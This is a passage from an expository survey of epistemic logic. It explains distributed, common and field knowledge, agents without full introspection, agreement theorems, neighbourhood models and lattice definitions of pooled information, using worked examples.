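Ågotnes and Wáng add an operator R_G, for "resolution", to describe the result of communication. R_G φ means that φ is true after the members of G have shared all their information. We evaluate it by replacing each member's accessibility relation with the intersection of all the members' relations, leaving everyone else's relation unchanged, and checking whether φ is true at the same world in the new model. Outsiders have common knowledge that the sharing takes place but do not learn what the members tell each other, as when people see a group go into a room for a meeting.

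We can translate any sentence about knowledge after the sharing into one about knowledge before it, as long as the sentence does not mention common knowledge. "Not" and "and" carry over unchanged, and the other rules are as follows.

| After G shares | Equivalent before G shares |
|---|---|
| R_G p, for a basic fact p | p |
| R_G K_i φ, for i in G | D_G R_G φ |
| R_G K_i φ, for i outside G | K_i R_G φ |
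| R_G D_H φ, if G and H overlap | D_{G∪H} R_G φ |
| R_G D_H φ, if they do not | D_H R_G φ |

Let G contain Ann and Bob, and let a stand for Ann. By the first two rules, R_G K_a p is equivalent to D_G p, so Ann will know a basic fact after the sharing exactly when it is distributed knowledge beforehand. For the Moore sentence the rules give

R_G K_a(p ∧ ¬K_a p) ↔ D_G(p ∧ ¬D_G p).

The right-hand side is a contradiction because it implies that p is distributed knowledge and, by the truth axiom, that p is not. So Ann cannot know the Moore sentence after the sharing, even though D_G(p ∧ ¬K_a p) is consistent.

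After the sharing, all members of G have the same relation, so common and distributed knowledge coincide within G. Basic facts that were distributed knowledge therefore become common knowledge.

Balbiani and colleagues drop the assumption that outsiders notice the meeting. Suppose Anne knows p, Bill knows that p implies q, and this is common knowledge among Anne, Bill and Cath. If Cath sees Anne and Bill share their knowledge, she learns that both now know q. If she does not notice them sharing, she still thinks Anne may not know q. If Anne later shares her knowledge with Cath, Bill does not find out. Whether a formula is true now depends on the history of who has shared with whom as well as on the world, and the rules that connect R with D are no longer valid.

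### Combining common and distributed knowledge

Ågotnes and Wáng found no general translation for common knowledge in a group H when only some members of H take part in the sharing. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets 2021) fills this gap with *common distributed knowledge*. A fact is common distributed knowledge among several groups when each group has distributed knowledge of it, each group has distributed knowledge that each group does, and so on. For groups G₁, …, Gₙ, we intersect the relations within each group and then follow chains of the resulting group relations. This is ordinary common knowledge when every group has one member and, for agents with partitions, ordinary distributed knowledge when there is only one group.

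In the nine-state example, suppose agent 1 reads all of agent 2's files, and both have common knowledge that she is doing so. Her cells become {1,2,3}, {4}, {5,6}, {7,8} and {9}, while his stay the same. The meet of the two partitions is now his partition, so at state 1 they have common knowledge that the state is at most 4. Before she read the files, this was common distributed knowledge between the group of both agents and the group containing only agent 2. Baltag and Smets give complete axioms for common distributed knowledge and prove that the logic is decidable. Their *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (2025) extends it to knowledge of values, such as a password, and to what groups would know on a given hypothesis.

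*Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge* (Shi 2025) allows common and distributed knowledge to be combined any finite number of times. If a and b are accessibility relations, their intersection, a·b, gives distributed knowledge. The relation a+b, which links worlds connected by a chain of a or b steps, gives common knowledge.

In Shi's example, Alice plays a card game against Bob and Carter. Bob and Carter share one card, which both can see, and Alice holds another. Alice looks at the shared card, and Bob and Carter look at hers. Alice now knows whatever follows from her own information and what Bob and Carter commonly knew, which corresponds to a·(b+c). Bob and Carter's common knowledge now corresponds to (b·a)+(c·a). Their common knowledge always includes everything Alice knows, because any chain of b·a and c·a steps is also a chain of b and c steps, and it stays within a because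 a is transitive.

The converse can fail. Suppose Alice cannot tell world u from v, Bob cannot tell u from m, and Carter cannot tell m from v, but each can tell every other pair of worlds apart. Then a·(b+c) connects u with v, while (b·a)+(c·a) does not, so at u Bob and Carter end up with common knowledge of something that Alice does not know. The operations · and + obey the laws of a lattice, which Shi uses as axioms in a complete logic.

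### Comparing what groups know

Baltag and Smets also add sentences that compare groups directly. Group A knows at least as much as group B at a world if B's members all leave open every world that A's members all leave open. With the penny and the quarter, Ann and Bob together know more than Carol, and exactly as much as Bob and Carol together. In the nine-state example, agent 1 knows more than agent 2 at state 1 and less at state 9, and at state 4 neither knows at least as much as the other.

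If agents have partitions and group A knows at least as much as group B, then A has distributed knowledge that it does. A's cell lies inside B's, and both groups have the same cells at every world in A's cell, so A knows at least as much as B at all of those worlds. Without negative introspection, this result can fail. For example, Sherlock Holmes's Watson knows about a break-in when the dog barks, but when it is silent he leaves open both the world with a break-in and the world without one. A deaf neighbour always leaves both worlds open. On a quiet night she knows as much as Watson, but she does not know that she does, because for all she knows there has been a break-in and Watson knows about it.

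### Field knowledge

In *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge*, Liang and Wáng (2024) give each agent a set of abilities, such as expertise in a subject. An agent can tell two states apart only if at least one of her abilities lets her do so. Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group can establish with all their abilities together, and its dual, field knowledge, is what they can establish with only the abilities they all share.

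In their example, Alice is a philosopher, Bob is a mathematician, and both play musical instruments. Alice knows that knowledge is not just justified true belief, Bob knows that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and both know that a standard piano has 88 keys. All three facts are distributed knowledge, but only the one about the piano is field knowledge.

Liang and Wáng's account of distributed knowledge gives the same results as intersection, although they present it as a departure from the usual account. The pooled abilities fail to separate two states exactly when no member's abilities separate them. Their concept of field knowledge is new, because it depends on how people know things as well as on which worlds they leave open. If Alice knows a fact only through philosophy and Bob knows it only through mathematics, it may be common knowledge between them without being field knowledge.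 Adding a member to the group never increases its field knowledge, because a new member cannot add to the abilities that everyone shares.

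## Agents who do not fully know their own minds

Agents with partitions have both positive and negative introspection, but many people are more like Watson in the Sherlock Holmes stories, who learns of a break-in from the dog's bark but learns nothing from its silence. Geanakoplos also notes that people take messages at face value, ignore unpleasant news, and forget. A mathematician who finds a proof of a conjecture knows it is true, but if she finds none, she does not know it is false.

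We can model these agents by keeping the worlds and requiring only that accessibility be reflexive, so that whatever an agent knows is still true. Either kind of introspection may then fail. Samet's *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* (1990) explains why a person with limited abilities might lack only negative introspection. Suppose she can know only propositions up to a certain complexity, and "I do not know φ" is at least as complex as φ. If φ is too complex for her to know, so is the fact that she does not know it. Positive introspection can still hold, because "I know that I know φ" may be no more complex than "I know φ".

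### Common knowledge is still reachability

Common knowledge hardly changes. Each level of "everyone knows" corresponds to one step along the agents' accessibility relations, whatever properties those relations have, so a proposition is still common knowledge exactly when it is true at every reachable state.

Geanakoplos describes common knowledge using belief-closed events, which he calls public. An event is public if everyone knows it whenever it is true. The smallest public event that includes a state s is the set of states reachable from s, and an event is common knowledge at s if and only if it contains that set.

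However, the sets of reachable states may no longer form a partition. Suppose Watson has a housemate who reacts to the dog exactly as he does. If the dog barks, the break-in is common knowledge between them. If it is silent, the break-in is not common knowledge, but neither knows that it isn't, because each thinks there may have been a break-in that both know about. Common knowledge can therefore lack negative introspection even when nobody has a false belief.

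### Carol and Bob

Distributed knowledge is more difficult. Crescenzi (2026), in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, gives an example with two states, adapted from Geanakoplos.

| Actual state | Carol leaves open | Bob leaves open | Both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Carol has full introspection but no information about which state holds. Bob, like Watson, knows at state 1 that the state is 1, but at state 2 he draws no conclusion from not knowing that it is 1. On the intersection definition of distributed knowledge, Bob and Carol together cannot identify state 2, because each considers both states possible there.

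But suppose Bob tells Carol everything he knows. She can reason that if the state were 1, he would know it. He does not, so she can conclude that the state is 2 and tell him. Since they can always find out the state by talking, Crescenzi argues that the group's relation should link each state only to itself.

### Seven ways to revise what one knows

In larger groups, the result depends on what each listener infers from what the others say. Crescenzi describes each kind of inference by a revision operator, which turns a knowledge operator K into one that is at least as detailed. There are three:

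- *Distributive closure* (d): if an agent knows several events that together entail e, she comes to know e.
- *Positive introspection* (+): if f is exactly the event that she knows some e, so that f = K(e), she comes to know f whenever it is true.
- *Full introspection* (±): she does the same when f = K(e) and also when f = ¬K(e), the event that she does not know e.

An agent who has heard from the others starts with the events that at least one member knows. In the example, somebody knows {1} at state 1 and nobody knows it at state 2, so the event that nobody knows {1} is {2}. Full introspection lets Carol know {2} at state 2, but positive introspection alone would not.

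An agent's revision type specifies which operators she uses and in what order. Every agent uses distributive closure. A non-introspective agent uses nothing else, so she has type d. An introspective agent can proceed in three ways, which gives six more types.

| What she reflects on | Positive introspection | Full introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that follows from the members' combined knowledge | d+d | d±d |
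| Which events at least one member knows | +d | ±d |
| What each member knows, taken separately | +ds | ±ds |

Suppose the actual state is s. With full introspection, an agent can rule out t unless she knows exactly the same things at both states. With positive introspection alone, she can rule out t only if she knows something at s that she does not know at t.

Given the same reports, a type always learns at least as much as any type above it or to its left in the table, and type d learns the least. Some types are not comparable. For example, +d sometimes learns things that d±d does not, and vice versa. The join of two such types is the weakest type that can make all the inferences of both. It is in the lower of their two rows and in the right-hand column, so the join of +d and d±d is ±d.

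### Why the order of inferences matters

Crescenzi illustrates the types with three agents and four states. The table lists the states that each agent leaves open.

| Actual state | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

At state 3, agent 1 knows that the state is 3 or 4. At state 4, no single agent knows this, because agent 1 considers state 1 possible and the others consider state 2 possible. Someone who reflects on which events at least one agent knows can therefore identify state 3.

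But the agents' combined knowledge is the same at states 3 and 4. At state 4, agent 1 can rule out state 2 and the others can rule out state 1, so together they know only that the state is 3 or 4. Someone who combines their knowledge before reflecting on it misses the clue and cannot tell the two states apart.

When all the initial knowledge comes from partitions, all seven types reach the same result. When the initial knowledge has positive introspection but may lack negative introspection, one of Crescenzi's lemmas implies that the level of introspection can still affect the result but the order cannot.

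### One wise man or two

Crescenzi defines distributed knowledge through a conversation in rounds. In each round, all agents tell each other their whole knowledge operators, then revise their own operators according to their types. An event is distributed knowledge at a state if somebody eventually knows it there. By then everybody has the same knowledge, so whatever was distributed knowledge has become common knowledge.

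The main theorem is that the group's distributed knowledge is what an agent would infer from the members' initial knowledge if that agent's type were the join of the members' types.

In the first case, one member already has the join of the group's types. She is the "wise man" of the traditional description, since the others need only tell her what they know and she can work out the rest. For example, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have types d, d+d and d±d. Agent 3 has the join, and after one round she can identify states 1 and 2 but cannot tell 3 from 4.

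In the second case, no member has the join. Everything is the same as before, except that agent 2 now has type +d. After the first round, agent 2 can identify state 3 when it obtains, but at state 4 he considers both 3 and 4 possible. Agent 3 still cannot tell these states apart. In the second round she learns what agent 2 has inferred, and at state 4 she reasons, as Carol did, that agent 2 would know if the state were 3, so it must be 4. The group can now identify every state, although no member could have done so from the others' initial knowledge alone.

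There are at most two such leading reasoners, because any two types in the same column are comparable. One has only positive introspection and the other has full introspection. Crescenzi calls the result a wisdom-of-crowd effect, in which the group learns as much as it would if one member had the join, but may take longer. The effect requires at least one member whose initial knowledge lacks positive introspection, as agent 1's does.

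The resulting relation is always contained in the intersection of the members' relations, so the group knows at least as much as it does under the standard definition. The new relation equals the intersection if everybody has a partition or nobody introspects, but it is strictly smaller in the example of Carol and Bob.

### Knowledge or inference?

It is debatable whether this still describes what the members know. At state 2, Carol and Bob each know only that the state is 1 or 2, and nothing more follows from that. To learn more, Carol needs the fact that Bob does not know that the state is 1. Neither of them knows this at first, so Bob cannot report it as something he knows. Carol learns it only because she can take his report to be complete, as Holmes learns from the dog's silence. Crescenzi's agents can do this because the knowledge operators they exchange also specify what each of them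 does not know.

So Crescenzi's notion covers both what the members know and what they could infer. The model allows two people to start with Bob's knowledge but reason with full introspection, in which case state 2 is distributed knowledge between them, although neither has any information that the other lacks. Crescenzi also evaluates claims about knowledge by what people know after the conversation. "Carol knows that the state is 2" is false at both states beforehand, but it counts as distributed knowledge at state 2 because she will know it afterwards.

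This is a good account of what a group can find out by talking, and it agrees with the standard definition for agents with partitions. But it can violate group monotonicity. Suppose there are three states, and Carol, whose type is d±d, leaves all of them open. Dora, who does not introspect, leaves open {1,2,3} at state 1, {1,2} at state 2 and {3} at state 3. Her information differs at each state, so Carol can always identify the state once she hears it.

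Now Eve joins them, with the cells {1,2} and {3} and the same type as Carol. Carol combines all the reports before she reflects on them, and the result is {1,2} at both state 1 and state 2, so she can no longer tell them apart, and neither can anyone else. Eve has told her nothing false, but with Eve's information added, Carol no longer sees the difference in what Dora knows. This would not happen if Carol reflected on each person's knowledge separately, or if Dora had positive introspection.

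### Agreement without partitions

Aumann's proof of the agreement theorem adds up probabilities over each agent's cells, which do not overlap. Without partitions, the sets of states an agent considers possible at different states may overlap. As Geanakoplos explains, such an agent makes decisions like someone with a partition but the wrong prior, so it is surprising that any agreement results still hold.

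Samet proved that the theorem holds without negative introspection, as long as agents have positive introspection and know only truths. Suppose an agent leaves open {1,2} at states 1 and 2, and {1,2,3,4} at states 3 and 4. If her posterior for e is 1/2 at all four states, then subtracting {1,2} from {1,2,3,4} shows that the probability of e given {3,4} is also 1/2. With finitely many states, we can repeat this subtraction until the states are divided into separate blocks, with her information the same throughout each block. Aumann's addition then works for these blocks. Samet also allows agents to "know" falsehoods, provided that the prior gives probability 0 to the states where they do and that every agent always leaves some state open.

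Such agents may still make bad bets. In an example from Geanakoplos, states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. An agent considers states 1 and 2 possible at state 1, only state 2 possible at state 2, and states 2 and 3 possible at state 3. A bet pays her 1 at state 2 and costs her 1 otherwise. Her probability of winning is 3/5 at states 1 and 3 and 1 at state 2, so she always accepts, although she loses 1/7 on average. Someone with no information will take the other side, and it can be common knowledge that both are betting. This cannot happen between agents with partitions and a common prior.

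Geanakoplos tried to replace positive introspection with a weaker condition called balancedness. We assign a weight, which may be negative, to each set of states that an agent might leave open. She is balanced with respect to an event E if we can choose the weights so that, for each state, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1 if the state is in E and 0 if it is not. The agent who always bets is balanced with respect to the set of all three states, because we can give {1,2} and {2,3} weight 1 and {2} weight −1. Geanakoplos claimed that agents cannot agree to disagree if they know only truths and are balanced with respect to every event that they know whenever it is true.

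Lederman disproves this claim in a chapter of his dissertation, *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*. His counterexample has five equally likely states. Agent 2's partition has the cells {1,2,3} and {4,5}. The states that agent 1 considers possible are {1,2} at states 1 and 2, {2,3} at state 3, {4,5} at state 4, and all five at state 5.

The event {1,2,3} is public. At each of its states, agent 1 gives {1,3} probability 1/2 and agent 2 gives it probability 2/3, so their disagreement is common knowledge. Yet agent 1 is balanced with respect to {1,2,3}, because we can give the set of all five states weight 1 and {4,5} weight −1. Both sets describe her information only at states 4 and 5, which are outside the event.

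Lederman's correction allows only sets that the agent might leave open at some state inside the event. This excludes agent 1, because states 1 and 3 would require {1,2} and {2,3} each to have weight 1, which would give state 2 a total of 2. The proof is then simple. Suppose an agent's posterior for e is q at every state in E. We multiply the equation μ(e ∩ P) = q μ(P) for each set P by its weight and add the results, which gives μ(e ∩ E) = q μ(E). Lederman calls the correction "mathematically trivial", but the corrected theorem also allows false beliefs. He also extends the theorem to infinitely many states, where truth and positive introspection alone do not guarantee agreement.

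## Knowledge operators without an accessibility relation

An agent like Watson, who can be ignorant of his own ignorance, still has an accessibility relation, so he knows everything that follows from what he knows. To describe people who reason less well, we can drop the relation and list the events the agent knows in each state. Logicians call this a neighbourhood model.

### Lists of known events

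Let Nᵢ(s) be agent i's list at state s. Her knowledge operator is

Kᵢ(e) = {s : e is in Nᵢ(s)}.

Every function from events to events has this form, so any restriction on knowledge has to come from conditions on the lists.

| Property | Condition on each list |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If it contains e, it contains every event that e entails |
| Finite conjunction | If it contains e and f, it contains e ∩ f |
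| Countable conjunction | If it contains e₁, e₂, e₃, …, it contains their intersection |
| Kripke property | It consists of all events that include the intersection of everything on the list |

Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model Itself?*, says that a list of known events has the Kripke property when it comes from an accessibility relation. The accessible states are then the intersection of all the events on the list. The Kripke property implies the other three properties.

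Probability provides natural examples of lists that don't come from an accessibility relation. Suppose that Ann believes whatever she thinks is at least 90% likely. In a fair lottery with ten tickets and one winner, she believes of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. Her beliefs are monotone but not closed under finite conjunction. If she believes only what has probability 1, her beliefs are closed even under countable conjunction, but they may still not come from an accessibility relation. When a number between 0 and 1 is drawn at random, she is certain of each number that it won't come up. The intersection of these beliefs is the empty event, which she does not believe. Partly because of this link with probability, Lismont and Mongin think neighbourhood models are a more natural picture of belief than accessible worlds.

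### Common belief from belief-closed events

Lismont and Mongin ask what remains of common belief if individual belief is only monotone. They keep their usual definition, on which e is common belief wherever everyone believes some belief-closed event that entails e. An event X is belief-closed when X ⊆ E(X), so

C(e) = the union of all E(X) such that X ⊆ e ∩ E(X).

This is still the greatest fixed point of the function that takes Y to E(e ∩ Y), and the proof needs only monotonicity.

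1. C(e) ⊆ E(e ∩ C(e)). Suppose that at s everyone believes X, which is belief-closed and entails e. Then X ⊆ E(X) ⊆ C(e), so X entails e ∩ C(e), and by monotonicity everyone believes e ∩ C(e) at s.
2. If Y ⊆ E(e ∩ Y), then Y ⊆ C(e). Let X be e ∩ Y. Since X ⊆ Y ⊆ E(X), X is belief-closed, and everyone believes it throughout Y.

Step 2 applies to every fixed point. It also applies when Y is E(e ∩ C(e)), so the inclusion in step 1 is an equality.

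The corresponding logic adds to propositional logic only the definition of E, a monotonicity rule for each individual and for C, the usual fixed-point axiom, and an induction rule (from φ → Eφ, infer Eφ → Cφ). Lismont and Mongin prove that this system is complete, so it proves every sentence true at every state of every monotone neighbourhood model. For each unprovable sentence, they construct a finite model where it is false. The system is weak enough to allow for people who believe nothing and people who believe a contradiction.

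### Believing two things but not both together

Common belief in this sense implies every finite level of "everyone believes", but the finite levels no longer imply common belief. One reason is that people may fail to combine their beliefs.

Suppose there are five equally likely states, and people believe whatever they give a probability of at least 2/3. Ann's cells are {1,2,3,4} and {5}, and Bob's are {1,2,3} and {4,5}. Let e be {1,2,4}. In states 1, 2 and 3, Ann gives e probability 3/4 and Bob gives it 2/3, so both believe it. In states 4 and 5, Bob gives it only 1/2, so E(e) is {1,2,3}. In states 1, 2 and 3, Ann gives {1,2,3} probability 3/4 and Bob is certain of it, so E²(e) is also {1,2,3}, as is every later level.

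So every finite level holds in state 1. But the conjunction of e and E(e) is {1,2}, which Ann thinks only 50% likely. Ann and Bob don't both believe any belief-closed event that entails e, because the only event inside e that they both believe at any state is e itself, and e is not belief-closed, since it is true at state 4 but Bob doesn't believe it there.

Without an accessibility relation, different definitions of common belief can also fail to be equivalent. In *Strong Completeness Theorems for Weak Logics of Common Belief*, Lismont and Mongin (2003) compare their own definition with two from game theory, leaving out the probabilities in the originals. All three require that a suitable belief-closed event X exist.

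| Definition | Conditions on X for e to be common belief at s | At state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lismont and Mongin | X entails e, and everyone believes X at s | No |
| Monderer and Samet | X is true at s, and everyone believes e throughout X | Yes, with X = {1,2,3} |
| Mertens and Zamir | X is true at s and entails e | No |

In possible-worlds models the first two definitions agree, and the third differs only in requiring e to be true. All three agree for monotone agents who believe only truths. Each level of "everyone knows" then entails the one before, so knowing the latest level is the same as knowing all the levels so far together. If there are also finitely many states, the levels must stop shrinking, and the event at which they stop is belief-closed. For true knowledge, the finite levels and the fixed point can therefore differ only if there are infinitely many states.

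### A limit state

Here is an example of such a gap. The states are 0, 1, 2, … and a further state L. At the numbered states, Ann and Bob have ordinary partitions, with cells {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5}, … for Ann and {0}, {1,2}, {3,4}, … for Bob. At L, each of them knows exactly the events that contain L and all but finitely many numbers. Let e be the event that the state is not 0.

| Level n | Ann knows the previous level | Bob knows the previous level | Eⁿ(e) |
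|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, …, L | 1, 2, 3, …, L | 2, 3, 4, …, L |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, …, L | 3, 4, 5, …, L | 3, 4, 5, …, L |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, …, L | 3, 4, 5, …, L | 4, 5, 6, …, L |

Each application of E removes one more number, so Eⁿ(e) contains L and every number above n. It lacks only finitely many numbers, so both agents still know it at L. Therefore, at L, everyone knows that everyone knows, to any finite depth, that the state is not 0.

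Yet every belief-closed event that contains L also contains 0. Suppose X is belief-closed and contains L. Both Ann and Bob know X at L, so X contains all but finitely many numbers. If X contains a number n > 0, both know X at n, so X includes Ann's cell and Bob's cell at n, one of which contains n − 1. Repeating this argument shows that X contains 0. So it is not common knowledge at L, in the fixed-point sense, that the state is not 0.

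Ann's knowledge at L is fairly ordinary. It is true and monotone, she knows the conjunction of any finite number of things she knows, and she has positive introspection. For each number n, she knows that the state is not n, but she does not know the conjunction of all these facts, since that would amount to knowing that the state is L. Likewise, she knows each level of the hierarchy but does not know that all of them hold.

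The fixed point matters more for joint action than the finite levels of knowledge do. Suppose Ann and Bob want to act together unless the state is 0, and each acts only when sure that both are acting. The event that they both act is then belief-closed and excludes 0, so it cannot contain L. Like Gray's generals, they never act at L, even though all those levels hold there.

Ann has no partition at L, but we can still describe her knowledge by the events that she knows whenever they are true. These events are the unions of her cells, and L can be added to a union only if the union contains all but finitely many numbers. Ann knows an event exactly where the largest of these events inside it is true. *Epistemic Foundations for Set-algebraic Representations of Knowledge* (Fukuda, 2018) shows that a collection of events can summarize an agent's knowledge in this way if and only if the agent reasons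 logically and has positive introspection.

### Iterating past the finite levels

We can still reach the fixed point by continuing the iteration past the finite levels. The next level is the event that everyone knows the conjunction of e and all the finite levels. In the example, L is the only state in every finite level, and nobody knows the event {L} at any state, so the next level is empty, as is the fixed point.

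Lismont defines the general process with ordinals, which extend counting beyond infinitely many steps. At each step, everyone must believe e together with all the earlier levels. The levels shrink until a further step changes nothing, which gives the greatest fixed point. Lismont proves that this process matches Barwise's shared situations and that the finite levels alone do not.

Even one further step may not be enough. In an example of Lismont's, the states are the real numbers from −2 to 2, and everyone has the same beliefs. If an event stretches from r to s, people believe it only in the interval that begins halfway between r and the next integer above r and ends halfway between s and the next integer below s. The example starts with the event that contains every state.

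| Stage | States that remain |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Level 2 | −1.25 to 1.25 |
| All finite levels | −1 to 1 |
| The next level | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| The level after that | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| A second infinite series of levels | 0 only |
| The next level | None |

After the first infinite series of steps, the interval runs from −1 to 1. The next integers towards the middle are then both 0, so the interval suddenly shrinks again. At state 1 every finite level holds, but people there do not believe this. Lismont and Mongin prove that no fixed number of steps is enough for all models. For every ordinal, they construct a monotone model that needs exactly that many.

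These complications disappear if everyone's beliefs satisfy countable conjunction. Fukuda notes that the finite levels are then equivalent to the fixed point, because someone who believes each level also believes all of them together. Belief with probability 1 satisfies this condition, even where no accessibility relation represents that belief. The usual equivalence therefore depends on how people combine their beliefs, and possible-worlds models are only one way to guarantee it.

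The usual proof that the logic of common knowledge is not compact requires that Ep, E²p, E³p, … and ¬Cp are never all true together. If p means "the state is not 0", they are all true at the limit state L, so the proof fails for monotone neighbourhood models. Lismont and Mongin left open in 2003 whether the monotone logic is compact, but proved that a weaker one is.

### People who miss consequences

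That weaker logic drops monotonicity, which causes a new problem. Suppose that whenever it is raining, Ann and Bob both believe that it is, but it never occurs to them that it is raining or snowing. "It is raining" is belief-closed and entails "it is raining or snowing". On Lismont and Mongin's definition, "it is raining or snowing" is then common belief whenever it is raining, although nobody believes it.

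Lismont and Mongin solve this by assuming that people draw consequences at least from belief-closed events. They call the assumption quasi-monotonicity: if X is belief-closed and entails Y, then everyone believes Y wherever everyone believes X. This guarantees a greatest fixed point. Their logic, unlike that of possible-worlds models, is also strongly complete, so whatever follows from a set of premises, even an infinite one, has a finite proof from some of them.

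*Formalizing common belief with no underlying assumption on individual beliefs* (Fukuda 2020) changes the definition of common belief instead. A *common basis* is an event B such that, whenever B is true, everyone believes B and everything that B entails. An event e is common belief at a state if some common basis is true there and everyone believes e at every state in that basis.

All the finite levels then follow without assuming anything about how people reason in general. If everyone believes e throughout B, then B entails E(e). Since B is a common basis, everyone believes E(e) throughout B, so B entails E²(e), and so on. For the same reason, whenever e is common belief, everyone believes that it is. "It is raining" is not a common basis for Ann and Bob, because they don't believe one of its consequences.

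If people believe only truths, common knowledge in this sense is monotone even when individual knowledge is not. Suppose e is common knowledge through B, and e entails f. Since everyone knows e throughout B and knowledge is true, B entails e, and therefore f. So everyone knows f throughout B.

When individual beliefs are monotone, a common basis is the same thing as a belief-closed event, and Fukuda's definition reduces to Monderer and Samet's. When they are not, the definition is very demanding, because a single missed consequence, however obscure, prevents an event from being a common basis. The definition applies to people who reason badly, but they have common belief under it only at states where they reason perfectly about some event. It does not explain how two people could have common belief about what they see when they have overlooked some remote consequence of it.

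### Dominated actions without monotone beliefs

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Iterated elimination removes all such actions, then those that have become dominated in the smaller game, and so on. By a standard result, if players commonly believe that they are all rational, and this belief is correct, they choose only actions that survive this process. Fukuda proves that, with his definition, the result holds even when beliefs are not monotone.

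A small game shows why the common basis matters. Ann chooses Up or Down, and Bob chooses Left or Right. Up gives Ann a higher payoff than Down whatever Bob does. Bob does better with Left if Ann chooses Up and with Right if she chooses Down. Down is therefore strictly dominated, and once it is eliminated, Right is strictly dominated too. Here a player counts as rational if they never choose an action while believing that another would give them a higher payoff.

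With ordinary non-monotone beliefs, Bob might believe that Ann is rational but fail to conclude that she will choose Up. But suppose Ann and Bob's rationality is common belief through a common basis B, and this belief is correct, so that they are rational throughout B.

1. "Up pays Ann more than Down" is true in every state, so B entails it and Ann believes it. Being rational, she chooses Up.
2. B therefore entails that Ann chooses Up, so Bob believes this too.
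3. He therefore believes that Left would pay him more than Right. Being rational, he chooses Left.

In larger games we can repeat the same steps for each round of elimination.

In a longer version of the 2021 paper, Fukuda (2024) asks whether the players must also commonly believe the model itself, as Aumann and others have suggested. In Fukuda's sense, players commonly believe the model only if, whenever a player believes an event, they commonly believe that she believes it. This condition rarely holds. In the nine-state example, agent 1 knows at state 1 that the state is at most 3, but it is not common knowledge that she knows this. Fukuda shows that the result on dominated actions does not require common belief in the model. If players have monotone and consistent beliefs, combine their beliefs, and are certain of their own actions and beliefs, any common belief in rationality is correct.

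### Pooling what is on the lists

Under the standard definition, a group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in every world that no member can rule out. Without an accessibility relation, this definition can give the wrong result. At L, Ann knows of each number that it is not the state, so L is the only state she has not ruled out. By the standard definition, Ann as a group of one would have distributed knowledge of {L}, although she does not know {L}.

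We can instead pool the events that people actually know. Event A is distributed knowledge at s if each member i knows some event Xᵢ at s, and the events X₁, …, Xₙ jointly entail A:

X₁ ∩ … ∩ Xₙ ⊆ A.

In a possible-worlds model, this gives the usual condition for distributed knowledge of A at s, that the intersection of the members' accessible sets lies inside A. The strongest event that member i knows at s is Pᵢ(s), the set of states accessible to her. If the intersection of these sets lies inside A, the members know events that jointly entail A, namely the sets Pᵢ(s). Conversely, if the members know events Xᵢ that jointly entail A, each Xᵢ includes Pᵢ(s), so the intersection of the accessible sets also lies inside A.

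At L, Ann and Bob can each contribute an event that excludes only finitely many numbers. Together they still exclude only finitely many, so they learn nothing new by pooling. At any numbered state, their two cells have only that state in common, so they can identify it by pooling.

Under this definition, distributed knowledge at s is true at s, because it follows from the members' contributions, which are all true there. It also includes whatever any single member knows, and never shrinks when someone joins, provided that each person knows at least the trivial event and can contribute it. Without monotonicity, however, a group of one can have distributed knowledge of something that its only member does not know, because distributed knowledge includes everything that follows from what she knows, and she may not know all of it.

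The definition is unsuitable for beliefs based on probability. Suppose that a fair lottery has three tickets and one winner, and that Ann, Bob and Carol each believe whatever is at least 2/3 likely. Ann contributes her belief that ticket 1 will lose, Bob that ticket 2 will, and Carol that ticket 3 will. The group then has distributed belief in a contradiction, even though all three have the same information and none of them believes a contradiction. They should instead pool their evidence and then work out the probabilities.

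### Information as a lattice

Guzmán, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Algebraic Structures from Concurrent Constraint Programming Calculi for Distributed Information in Multi-Agent Systems*, reach the same formula from pieces of information instead of states. Their framework comes from concurrent constraint programming, where processes add constraints, such as "x is greater than 42", to a shared store. One constraint is below another if the second implies it. The constraints form a complete lattice, so any set of them has a join, which combines all their information, and a meet, which is the most informative constraint that each of them implies.

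Each agent i has a function sᵢ, where sᵢ(c) is the information that i believes the constraint c. The function must preserve joins, because believing several constraints together is the same as believing each of them.

The group's function D should lie below every sᵢ, because if any member believes c, the group has c. The greatest function below them all is "somebody believes c", but it does not preserve joins, since Ann may believe c and Bob d without anyone believing both. Guzmán and colleagues therefore define D as the greatest function that lies below every sᵢ and preserves joins. Because D is the greatest such function, the group has no more than these two conditions require.

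In completely distributive lattices, where even infinite joins and meets distribute over each other, they prove that D(c) is the meet of all combinations of members' beliefs that jointly imply c. The events in a state space form such a lattice, with intersection as the join and union as the meet. In that lattice, the formula for D(c) becomes the definition from the previous subsection, in which the members' events X₁, …, Xₙ jointly entail A.

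The lattice definition is more general in that it covers kinds of information that do not correspond to sets of states, including information whose lattice is not distributive. But because sᵢ preserves infinite joins, an agent whose constraints are all the events in a state space must have an accessibility relation, so the definition excludes Ann's knowledge at the limit state.

Guzmán and colleagues also allow infinite groups, because a running program may keep creating new agents. An infinite group can know more than any of its finite subgroups. Suppose the states are again 0, 1, 2, … and L, but now each number n has an agent who can tell only whether the state is n. At L, agent n knows only that the state is not n. A finite group can therefore rule out only finitely many numbers, while all the agents together can rule out every number and identify L. Guzmán and colleagues give a sufficient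 condition for some finite subgroup to have all the information the infinite group has, and show that without this condition there may be no such subgroup. This matters in practice because, if an infinite group's information is contradictory, a programmer may want to know whether finitely many agents are responsible.

### Groups picked out by description

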